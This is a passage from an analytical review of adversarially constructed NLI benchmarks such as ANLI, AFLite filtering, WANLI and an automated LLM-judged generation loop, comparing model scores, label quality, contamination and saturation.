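Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested a wider range of models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They trained 18 models on SNLI and MultiNLI and evaluated them on ANLI's development sets. The models ranged from very small versions of BERT to the largest DeBERTa models, which were among the strongest at the time.

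About half of the models scored at chance on A1, while the stronger ones scored well above chance. On A2 and A3, nearly all models except the largest DeBERTa ones scored at chance, and RoBERTa-Large, the target model, scored markedly below chance. So the examples were hard for models they weren't written against, and harder still for the target.

Most other models also score at about chance on the test. This supports the method, because models about as strong as RoBERTa should have scored much better if the writers had found only RoBERTa's quirks. But it also makes the test a poor way to rank those models. On 1,000 examples, a model that guesses can score anywhere from about 30% to 36%, so the order of a dozen such models is mostly luck.

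Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern on AdversarialQA, the three sets of adversarial questions that Kaushik and colleagues later used as tests. Phang's group drew no strong conclusions from either dataset because only two of their 18 models, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, had been targets.

### What automatic filtering shows

To get more evidence, Phang and colleagues replaced the human writers with a procedure that they could repeat for every model. Their main experiment uses AFLite, an algorithm that starts with an ordinary dataset and removes the examples that a chosen model, the adversary, makes easy to classify. They adapted it for test data as follows:

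1. They train the adversary on a small part of the training data (10% for SNLI and MultiNLI) and record the list of numbers with which it represents each example internally.
2. They train many simple classifiers on these lists, each on a different random part of the training examples.
3. For each test example, they calculate the share of these classifiers that predict the correct label.
4. They delete the test examples for which this share reaches a threshold, along with the most predictable training examples, and repeat from step 2 until there is little left to delete.

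Each of the 18 models served as the adversary on SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense. For most adversaries, the first pass removed more than half of the test examples.

Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set, but none scored above 45% on the examples left after filtering with the strongest DeBERTa model. In general, stronger adversaries led to lower scores, but the weakest models' scores rose slightly on three of the four datasets as the adversary became stronger. One explanation Phang and colleagues offer is that weak models rely on simple rules of thumb. A weak adversary leaves behind the examples that break those rules, while a strong adversary classifies them correctly and so removes them.

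The ranking of the models also depended on which adversary filtered the data, especially on SNLI and MultiNLI. Some of this is noise, because when all 18 models score between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move one of them several places. But noise can't explain what happened when Phang and colleagues tested a pre-trained model on a dataset filtered with that same model. Apart from the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall, the models dropped several places, and none rose. Luck alone would have raised some of the models in the middle of the ranking.

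The filter also kept too many disputed examples. Five people labeled each test example in SNLI and MultiNLI, and their agreement was lower in the filtered sets, especially when the adversary was stronger. Agreement was high on the examples deleted in the first pass, whichever model did the filtering.

These results are about filtering, and only some of them have a counterpart for examples that people wrote:

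| | Filtering with AFLite | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| Harder for models in general | Yes, on all four datasets | Yes, most of 18 models at chance on A2 and A3 |
| Extra penalty for the adversary or target | Yes, for all but the weakest models | Yes for RoBERTa-Large, on A2 and A3 |
| Ranking depends on the adversary or target | Yes, most clearly on SNLI and MultiNLI | BERT and RoBERTa change places, but there are too few targets to say more |
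| Too many low-agreement examples | Yes, increasingly with stronger adversaries | Phang and colleagues did not test this |

The two methods should differ most in the last row. AFLite deletes examples from an existing pool, and nobody checks the labels of those that remain. ANLI's verifiers rejected about half of the apparent successes, which must have removed many disputed labels, but the share of ambiguous examples still rose from round to round.

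A future round may distort model rankings more than ANLI did if it targets one of the strongest models. Filtering distorted the rankings most when the adversary was in that group, and ANLI's targets were not. Phang and colleagues advise researchers to test a wide range of models and never to judge an adversarial dataset's difficulty by the score of the model it was built against.

### One model's weaknesses or the task itself?

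Samuel Bowman, who also worked on the filtering study, and George Dahl made a broader objection in 2021, in *What Will It Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* They argued that building a test from current models' failures guarantees low scores but obscures the abilities the test is supposed to measure. What the test covers then depends on what one model happened to get wrong. Skills the model already has drop out of the test, even if they are central to the task and a later model lacks them. Bowman and Dahl proposed better-designed tests with more reliable labels and more examples.

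A model's ANLI score depends heavily on how it handles numbers. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all numerals from the test pairs, four open language models kept 96% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy on MultiNLI but only 65% to 71% on ANLI. ANLI probably has so many numerical examples partly because numbers fooled BERT and RoBERTa, but the choice of premises also matters, since Wikipedia passages are full of dates.

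Kiela and colleagues discussed the same worry in *Dynabench*, also in 2021. They conceded that nobody can collect examples against models that don't exist yet. They proposed targeting several different architectures, replacing them as better models appear, and combining adversarial examples with naturally collected ones so that tests cover both average and worst-case performance.

Varying the target models should help, since it spreads the disadvantage over several models. But if each round replaces the targets with the best models available, each new test is biased against those models, and a slightly weaker model from another family may score higher. Researchers could avoid this by leaving the current targets out of the ranking, but it would then omit the models that people most want to know about.

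Researchers have done little to renew the NLI test. The fourth round on Dynabench was small, and studies published as late as November 2026 still use the three original rounds. The case for updating the test as models improve therefore rests mostly on the plan, with little experience to support it.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied how long tests keep their value. They call a test saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models and are close to the highest level that seems reachable. To measure this, they take the gap between the best and the fifth-best score, divide it by its estimated standard error to get *R*, and compute

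S = exp(−R²).

The index is close to 1 when the top five models are practically tied, and close to 0 when their scores are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues found that 29 of the 60 language-model tests they examined were highly saturated. Older tests tended to be more saturated, and keeping the test data private made no clear difference. They suggest that adversarial or continually updated collection may delay saturation, and give Dynabench as an example. But the 60 tests don't include Dynabench, and they don't publish the index for ANLI, which is included.

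### ANLI scores since 2020

Large language models were not targets in any of the three rounds, so they don't have RoBERTa's disadvantage, though they may share some of its weaknesses. GPT-3 scored close to chance in 2020, and according to Madaan and colleagues, developers then mostly stopped reporting NLI scores for new models. Later results come mainly from academic studies. The most recent are from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis and from *The ROI of Small Examples*, a study by Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) of how best to fill a prompt with solved examples.

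| Published | Model | Solved examples in the prompt | Test | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, base version | A few | A3 | At most 70% | Madaan and colleagues |
| November 2026 | Gemma 3 27B | None | A3 | 60.0 (F1) | Perez and colleagues |
| November 2026 | Gemma 3 27B | 24 | A3 | 66.8 (F1) | Perez and colleagues |
| November 2026 | GPT-4o | None | Mean of three rounds | 71.4% | Talman and Chatzikyriakidis |
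| November 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | None | Mean of three rounds | 75.2% | Talman and Chatzikyriakidis |
| November 2026 | Grok 4.7, with reasoning | None | Mean of three rounds | 77.9% | Talman and Chatzikyriakidis |

The F1 scores are averages over the three labels. Perez and colleagues tested five other small and medium-sized models, which scored between 45.5 and 61.5 without examples and between 50.4 and 64.1 with the best choice of examples. For comparison, the RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues trained on ANLI averages 56.1% over the three rounds.

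The rows don't form a clean time series. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and A3 is harder than the three rounds are on average. OLMo 3 32B, for instance, scored 56.8% on A3 but averaged 64.0% across all three rounds. If Grok's scores followed the same pattern, it would get about 71% on A3, only slightly more than Llama scored in 2024.

Grok is also the only model in the table that reasoned before answering, and it was tested on only the first 400 examples of each round. Developers don't seem to have published ANLI scores for the strongest models of late 2026, so the best score a current model could reach is unknown and may be higher than 78%.

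For models that nobody targeted, ANLI seems to be a better test than MultiNLI. OLMo 3 comes in two sizes trained on the same data, and the larger model beat the smaller by 10 points on ANLI but by only half a point on MultiNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight language models, including both of these. The smaller OLMo nearly tied for first place on MultiNLI but came last on ANLI, while Grok came second to last on MultiNLI and first on ANLI. The ANLI ranking is closer to what the models' size and general ability would suggest. For the five best of these models, ANLI's saturation index is about 0.1 on the 1,200 examples that Grok saw, which Akhtar and colleagues would class as low. The top five models of late 2026 could well score closer together.

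### What a low or a high score can hide

A language model can score badly because of how researchers ask the question. Madaan and colleagues found that their models did poorly on ANLI without solved examples and much better with one, but improved little beyond about ten. A model may also give one label too often, regardless of the pair. On A1, Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same label to 56% of the pairs, although each label is right for only a third of them. Correcting for such preferences raised OLMo 3 32B's average from 61.6% to 64.0%.

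Doubtful labels lower the scores of good models too. If the test sets have as many wrong or ambiguous labels as the linguist found in the development sets, and Grok got all of those examples wrong, they would account for about a third of its errors. Grok scored 71.8% on MultiNLI but 98.2% on new pairs in the same style, from which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had removed every pair with a disputed label. The new pairs were also easier in other ways, so disputed labels probably explain only part of the gap.

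High scores may reflect contamination, meaning that a model saw the test during training. ANLI's files, including the test labels and the writers' explanations, have been public for years. Madaan and colleagues checked two models they had trained themselves, looking for eight-token sequences that appeared in both a test example and the training data. Nearly every ANLI example had at least one. They found no convincing sign that this overlap had raised the scores, but the check is weak because so few examples without overlap were left for comparison. They did not check the 405B model in the table.

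Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training data of an earlier OLMo version for 13-word sequences from the examples. They found the premises of 72% of the A1 examples, 71% of the A2 examples and 34% of the A3 examples, but only 1% to 4% of the hypotheses long enough to check. The training data evidently included the Wikipedia articles but little of what the annotators wrote about them. The search would miss reformatted copies of the dataset, and no one outside the companies can run it on the training data of GPT-4o or Grok.

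A model trained on the articles may be able to label some hypotheses without the premise. For example, if it has learned who wrote *The Sound and the Fury*, it can reject the claim that Two Chainz did. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the premises, GPT-4o kept 37% of its above-chance accuracy on ANLI, compared with 26% on MultiNLI. The other five models for which they report this figure kept between 15% and 33% on ANLI. Some of this remaining accuracy comes from artifacts in the hypotheses, because on A2 and A3 most models lost less accuracy on hypotheses that a simple word-based classifier could label. The rest could be knowledge of the subject. BERT and RoBERTa had much less world knowledge, so the writers had little reason to avoid facts that a later model would have learned.

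## Can language models do the annotators' work?

People spent well over a thousand hours writing the ANLI examples that fooled a classifier, and more hours checking them. A language model could save some of that time by suggesting text to human writers, writing the hypotheses itself or checking the labels. Each use needs its own test, because a model that writes useful hypotheses may still check their labels poorly.

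### Suggesting text to a human writer

In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) gave crowdworkers a "generative annotation assistant" for a question answering task, not NLI. A worker highlighted an answer in a Wikipedia passage and could press a button to get a question for it. The worker could then edit the question, reject it, ask for another or ignore the assistant. In some groups, the assistant also suggested the answer.

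The assistant was the language model BART, trained on ordinary questions, on questions that people had written to fool earlier models, or on both. It could first suggest the questions to which BART assigned the highest probability, those that the target model answered worst, or those where the target model had the lowest confidence. Bartolo and colleagues randomly assigned workers to 20 setups and collected 2,000 training questions from each. Other workers checked every question. In the adversarial setups, workers earned a bonus for each question confirmed to have fooled the target model, but they could also submit questions that it answered correctly.

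The table shows five of the setups. In the last three, the assistant started with the questions that the target model answered worst. The last two columns give F1 scores for a model trained on each set of questions. The first column is for a test on adversarial questions that people had written against BERT, and the second is for MRQA, a collection of tests from many domains.

| Setup | Median seconds per question | Confirmed successes | Seconds per success | Adversarial test | MRQA |
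|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus, no assistant | 57.2 | 0.63% | 11,537 | 28.3 | 52.0 |
| Bonus, no assistant | 61.5 | 1.86% | 4,863 | 34.2 | 58.8 |
| No bonus, suggested questions | 55.6 | 4.02% | 1,760 | 26.1 | 54.3 |
| Bonus, suggested questions | 63.9 | 6.30% | 1,262 | 34.9 | 56.7 |
| Bonus, suggested questions and answers | 44.2 | 9.46% | 668 | 36.2 | 55.2 |

Workers who got the most help needed about a seventh as much time per success as unassisted workers. Even workers who weren't trying to fool a model succeeded twice as often with these suggestions as unassisted workers who were trying to fool one. Many of the suggestions were probably bad questions, since a model will also fail on a question that makes no sense, but a worker can repair a bad question or use it as a starting point.

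The extra successes did not make the data better for general training. Models trained on the unassisted adversarial questions scored higher on MRQA than models trained on data from any of the 15 assisted adversarial setups. Assistance did raise scores on the hardest adversarial tests, by up to 6.1 points on the one in the table. But the assistants behind the largest gains had been trained on the training questions from that test's dataset, so the data they helped produce partly prepared the model for that test.

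Fewer than 2% of the questions in the second row fooled the target model, yet they were much better training data than the ordinary ones. Kaushik and colleagues, using several times as much data, had found ordinary questions slightly better on a similar collection of tests. Both results suggest that the value of adversarial writing comes more from trying to fool the model than from succeeding.

It's unclear how much of the time saved would carry over to NLI. A hypothesis is shorter than a question with its answer, and the pre-filled text boxes that Bowman and colleagues tried for NLI neither saved time nor improved the training data.

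### Imitating human attacks

A model can also learn from the hypotheses people wrote in one round and generate similar ones. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023) trained T5, a text-generating model, on the A1 training set to reproduce each human-written hypothesis from its premise and label. T5 then wrote new hypotheses for the same premises. The researchers chose T5 because it was about as good at NLI as the BERT-Large classifier they wanted to improve, so that any gain would not come from a more capable model.

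This direct imitation often produced hypotheses with the wrong label. A second method used a small classifier on T5's internal activations after each word to steer T5 towards text with the intended label. The results tend to recombine what people wrote. For example, T5 produced "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016" from one hypothesis about the population of Nassau County and another about the Crystal Mountain Resort.

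The researchers tested whether training on the generated examples helped a model on later rounds of human-written ones. They took a BERT-Large model already trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and A1, trained it further on the generated examples, and measured its accuracy on all three rounds.

| Further training | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| A1 hypotheses with words replaced automatically | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
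| Direct imitation of SNLI and MultiNLI | 22.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| Direct imitation of A1 | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Steered imitation of A1 | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Imitating A1 raised accuracy on both later rounds by 7 to 11 points, while swapping words or imitating ordinary data did little or lowered it. So something in the A1 hypotheses was worth copying, and not only in the ones that fooled BERT. By Potts's count, BERT had been right about 82% of the 16,900 A1 training examples, although the study treats them all as successful attacks.

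It is less clear what the classifier learned. The researchers checked 100 examples from each method and found the right label on only 39% of the direct imitations, barely more than chance, compared with 78% of the steered ones. Yet the direct imitations helped almost as much. Even from labels that are mostly wrong, a classifier can learn how people phrase a hypothesis when asked for a contradiction, though it can't learn much about inference. After training on ANLI, RoBERTa reached about 42% on A2 and A3 from the hypothesis alone, close to the best scores in the table. I suspect a good part of the gain came from copying the writers' habits. Testing the retrained classifier without premises would show whether it did.

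The researchers also varied how many human examples T5 learned from. With about 1,000, the generated data still raised accuracy to 36.5% on A2 and 36.1% on A3, but with 200 or fewer it didn't help. The classifier had trained on all of A1 in every case, so these results don't show that 1,000 human examples are enough. Nobody tried to fool the improved classifier, so it may have new weaknesses that A2 and A3 don't reveal because they were written against other models.

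### Drafts from a model, labels from people

For WANLI, Liu and colleagues had GPT-3 write the examples and people label them. For each MultiNLI pair on which their RoBERTa model had wavered, they found four others with the same label and similar representations in the model, then gave GPT-3 all five as examples for writing a new pair. One group included a premise that each part has a 5 percent probability of being free of defects and a hypothesis that each has a 95 percent chance of a defect. From that group, GPT-3 wrote the premise "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and the hypothesis "99 percent of the seats were occupied."

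A program removed copies and malformed text, then kept the half of the new pairs on which RoBERTa's predictions varied most during training. Two workers labelled each remaining pair without relying on the intended label, and could also revise or discard the pair. Overall, workers kept 107,885 of 118,724 pairs and revised only 3.5% of the pairs they kept. In pilot studies, workers who revised more freely often reintroduced familiar annotation artifacts.

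The human labels were necessary. The filter had kept equal numbers of intended entailments, neutrals and contradictions, but annotators labelled only 15% of the final pairs as contradictions. They must have relabelled or discarded more than half of the intended contradictions. The GPT-3 version was small by today's standards, and a current model would presumably do better.

WANLI can also be compared directly with ANLI as training data. The table gives RoBERTa-Large's accuracy after training on each dataset. The first three tests are independent of all the training sets: a hand-built set of linguistic diagnostics, HANS, and four small entailment tests from the BIG-Bench collection.

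| Training data | Pairs | Diagnostics | HANS | BIG-Bench | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 393,000 | 68.5% | 78.1% | 64.7% | 32.4% |
| ANLI | 163,000 | 65.7% | 80.6% | 77.1% | 55.2% |
| WANLI | 103,000 | 72.7% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 41.1% |
| ANLI and WANLI | 266,000 | 72.8% | 88.6% | 84.9% | 56.6% |

WANLI's pairs, mostly machine-written, were better training data than ANLI's on all three independent tests, by 7 to 9 points, even though there were fewer of them. ANLI was better only on its own test. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the text, because people labelled every WANLI pair but only a small part of ANLI's training set. It does show that writing is easier to hand over to a model than labelling.

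WANLI has weaker artifacts in its hypotheses than MultiNLI, but it also has artifacts in its premises. A simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 41.6% on WANLI, compared with 49.6% on an equally large sample of MultiNLI. GPT-3 wrote WANLI's premises as well as its hypotheses, and a classifier that saw only the premise scored 42.9%. Such a classifier can't beat chance on MultiNLI, where every premise comes with all three labels.

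### A loop without people

The system that Kazoom and colleagues described in August 2026 replaces both the writers and the verifiers. Its target model is RoBERTa-base, trained on SNLI. One round goes as follows:

1. For a premise and a target label, a search program finds six SNLI examples with similar premises, two for each label. It ranks them by 0.83 × similarity of meaning + 0.17 × overlap of words, after putting both scores on the same scale.
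2. Llama 4 Scout, a language model, reads these examples and writes a one-sentence hypothesis that should have the target label.
3. The pair survives only if the target model gets it wrong and the three judges, Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, all choose the target label.
4. The small neural network chooses among groups of similar failures, using statistics such as a group's size, its mix of labels and how unsure the target model is about it.
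5. The target model trains on the chosen failures mixed with original SNLI examples, and the next round begins.

For each search method, the filters kept about 6,000 to 6,600 of roughly 30,000 candidates. The success rate isn't comparable with the ANLI writers' rate, because the target model is weaker and it's unclear whether the 30,000 already exclude pairs the model classified correctly.

To see which steps matter, Kazoom and colleagues removed them one at a time. These are the scores on SNLI:

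| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Target model before retraining | 88.48% |
| Full method | 92.60% |
| Without judges | 91.68% |
| Choosing single failures instead of groups | 90.85% |
| Choosing groups at random | 89.70% |
| Keeping pairs that the target model got right | 89.15% |
| Without similar examples in the prompt | 88.18% |

Focusing on the target model's failures appears to matter much more than checking their labels. However, there are several problems with these results.

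The baseline looks low. pepa, the target model's developer, reports 90.0% in *roberta-base-snli* on 9,824 examples, the size of SNLI's test set. The improvement over that figure is 2.6 points instead of 4.1.

A bigger problem is that *VAULT* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) had described the same system a year earlier, without groups of failures or a network to choose among them. Its main results match those of the 2026 paper to the second decimal on all three datasets. If the simpler system already reached 92.60%, then choosing among the failures added nothing, and it's hard to see why choosing them badly would lower the score by up to three points. The 2026 paper may have reused the older scores. Either way, it is weak evidence that a system can learn which failures are worth training on.

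### The 75% baseline on ANLI

Kazoom and colleagues' ANLI scores for RoBERTa-base, which start at 75.04% before any retraining, aren't believable as they stand. They call the data a test set but don't name the round. RoBERTa-Large, a bigger model with more training data, averaged 31.1% in Nie and colleagues' results and did not exceed 47.6% on any round. In the WANLI comparison, it reached only 55.2% even after training on ANLI itself. A score of 75% would also put RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters, ahead of GPT-4o, which averaged 71.4% in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's tests.

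The same target model scored only 54.67% on MultiNLI, which is normally much easier than ANLI. T5-XXL, in the same results table, shows the usual pattern, scoring 57.87% on ANLI and 91.77% on MultiNLI. The researchers may have swapped the two datasets. If so, 75% on MultiNLI would make sense for a model trained on SNLI, but 55% on ANLI would still be too high. Or they may have tested on ANLI's training examples, most of which the original target models had got right. Both explanations are guesses, and until someone reproduces the setup, the reported gains on ANLI and MultiNLI are weak evidence of resistance to human attacks.

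### What is lost without people?

Three judges are a strong safeguard only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each judge accepts 20% of wrong labels. If the judges err independently, all three accept only 0.8%. But if half of each judge's mistakes come from a flaw that all three share, about 10% of the wrong labels get through. This difference could matter a good deal because wrong labels are concentrated among the examples the target model fails on.

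The system also throws out a correctly labelled hypothesis if the target model and even one judge misread it in the same way, although such a hypothesis exposes exactly the kind of weakness that the loop should find. Kazoom and colleagues measured neither effect. *VAULT* mentions "human validation" of the retained examples, but its method section describes only model judges, and the 2026 paper reports no human check. Asking people to label a few hundred of the accepted pairs would be a cheap way to estimate how many are wrong.

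In the researchers' comparison, Gemma alone accepted 16,147 pairs, Gemma and Qwen together accepted 9,312, and all three judges accepted 6,438. Adding the other two judges therefore removed 60% of the pairs Gemma had accepted. Some of those pairs must have had wrong labels, but a unanimous vote, like the agreement rules for human verifiers, also removes difficult pairs with correct labels. If each judge independently has a 60% chance of getting a pair right, the pair passes only 22% of the time. Kazoom and colleagues conceded in 2025 that unanimity may discard useful borderline cases, but they did not examine the rejected pairs to see how many there were.

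More judges gave better training data, with SNLI accuracy rising from 91.02% with one judge to 91.49% with two and 92.13% with three. Oddly, the scores for one and two judges are below the 91.68% reported for no judges. With three much smaller judge models, accuracy was 90.96%. The setups may have differed slightly, and gaps of half a point could be chance, but weak judges don't seem worth using.

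Generated hypotheses may also cover a narrower range than human ones. WANLI's generator produced few contradictions, and Proebsting and Poliak measured how often newer models repeat stock phrases. The hypotheses that Kazoom and colleagues generated averaged 16 to 17 words, compared with 11 in ANLI, and often contained "could" and "would". They did not tag the hypotheses by inference type, so it is unknown whether the set includes the date arithmetic, wordplay and implied meanings that people used against ANLI's target models. The printed samples, such as "The coffee shop is empty" and "The restaurant has a lot of tables", resemble ordinary SNLI hypotheses. That may be because the premises and the examples in the prompt came from SNLI, whose captions contain little that calls for calculation.

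A system like this also needs judges that are better at the task than the target model. This is easy when the target is RoBERTa-base and each judge is more than a hundred times its size. When the target is one of the strongest models available, no better model exists to check the labels, and a hypothesis that fools the target will often fool the judges too. People could still use a model's suggestions to find such hypotheses faster, but a person would have to decide which label is correct.
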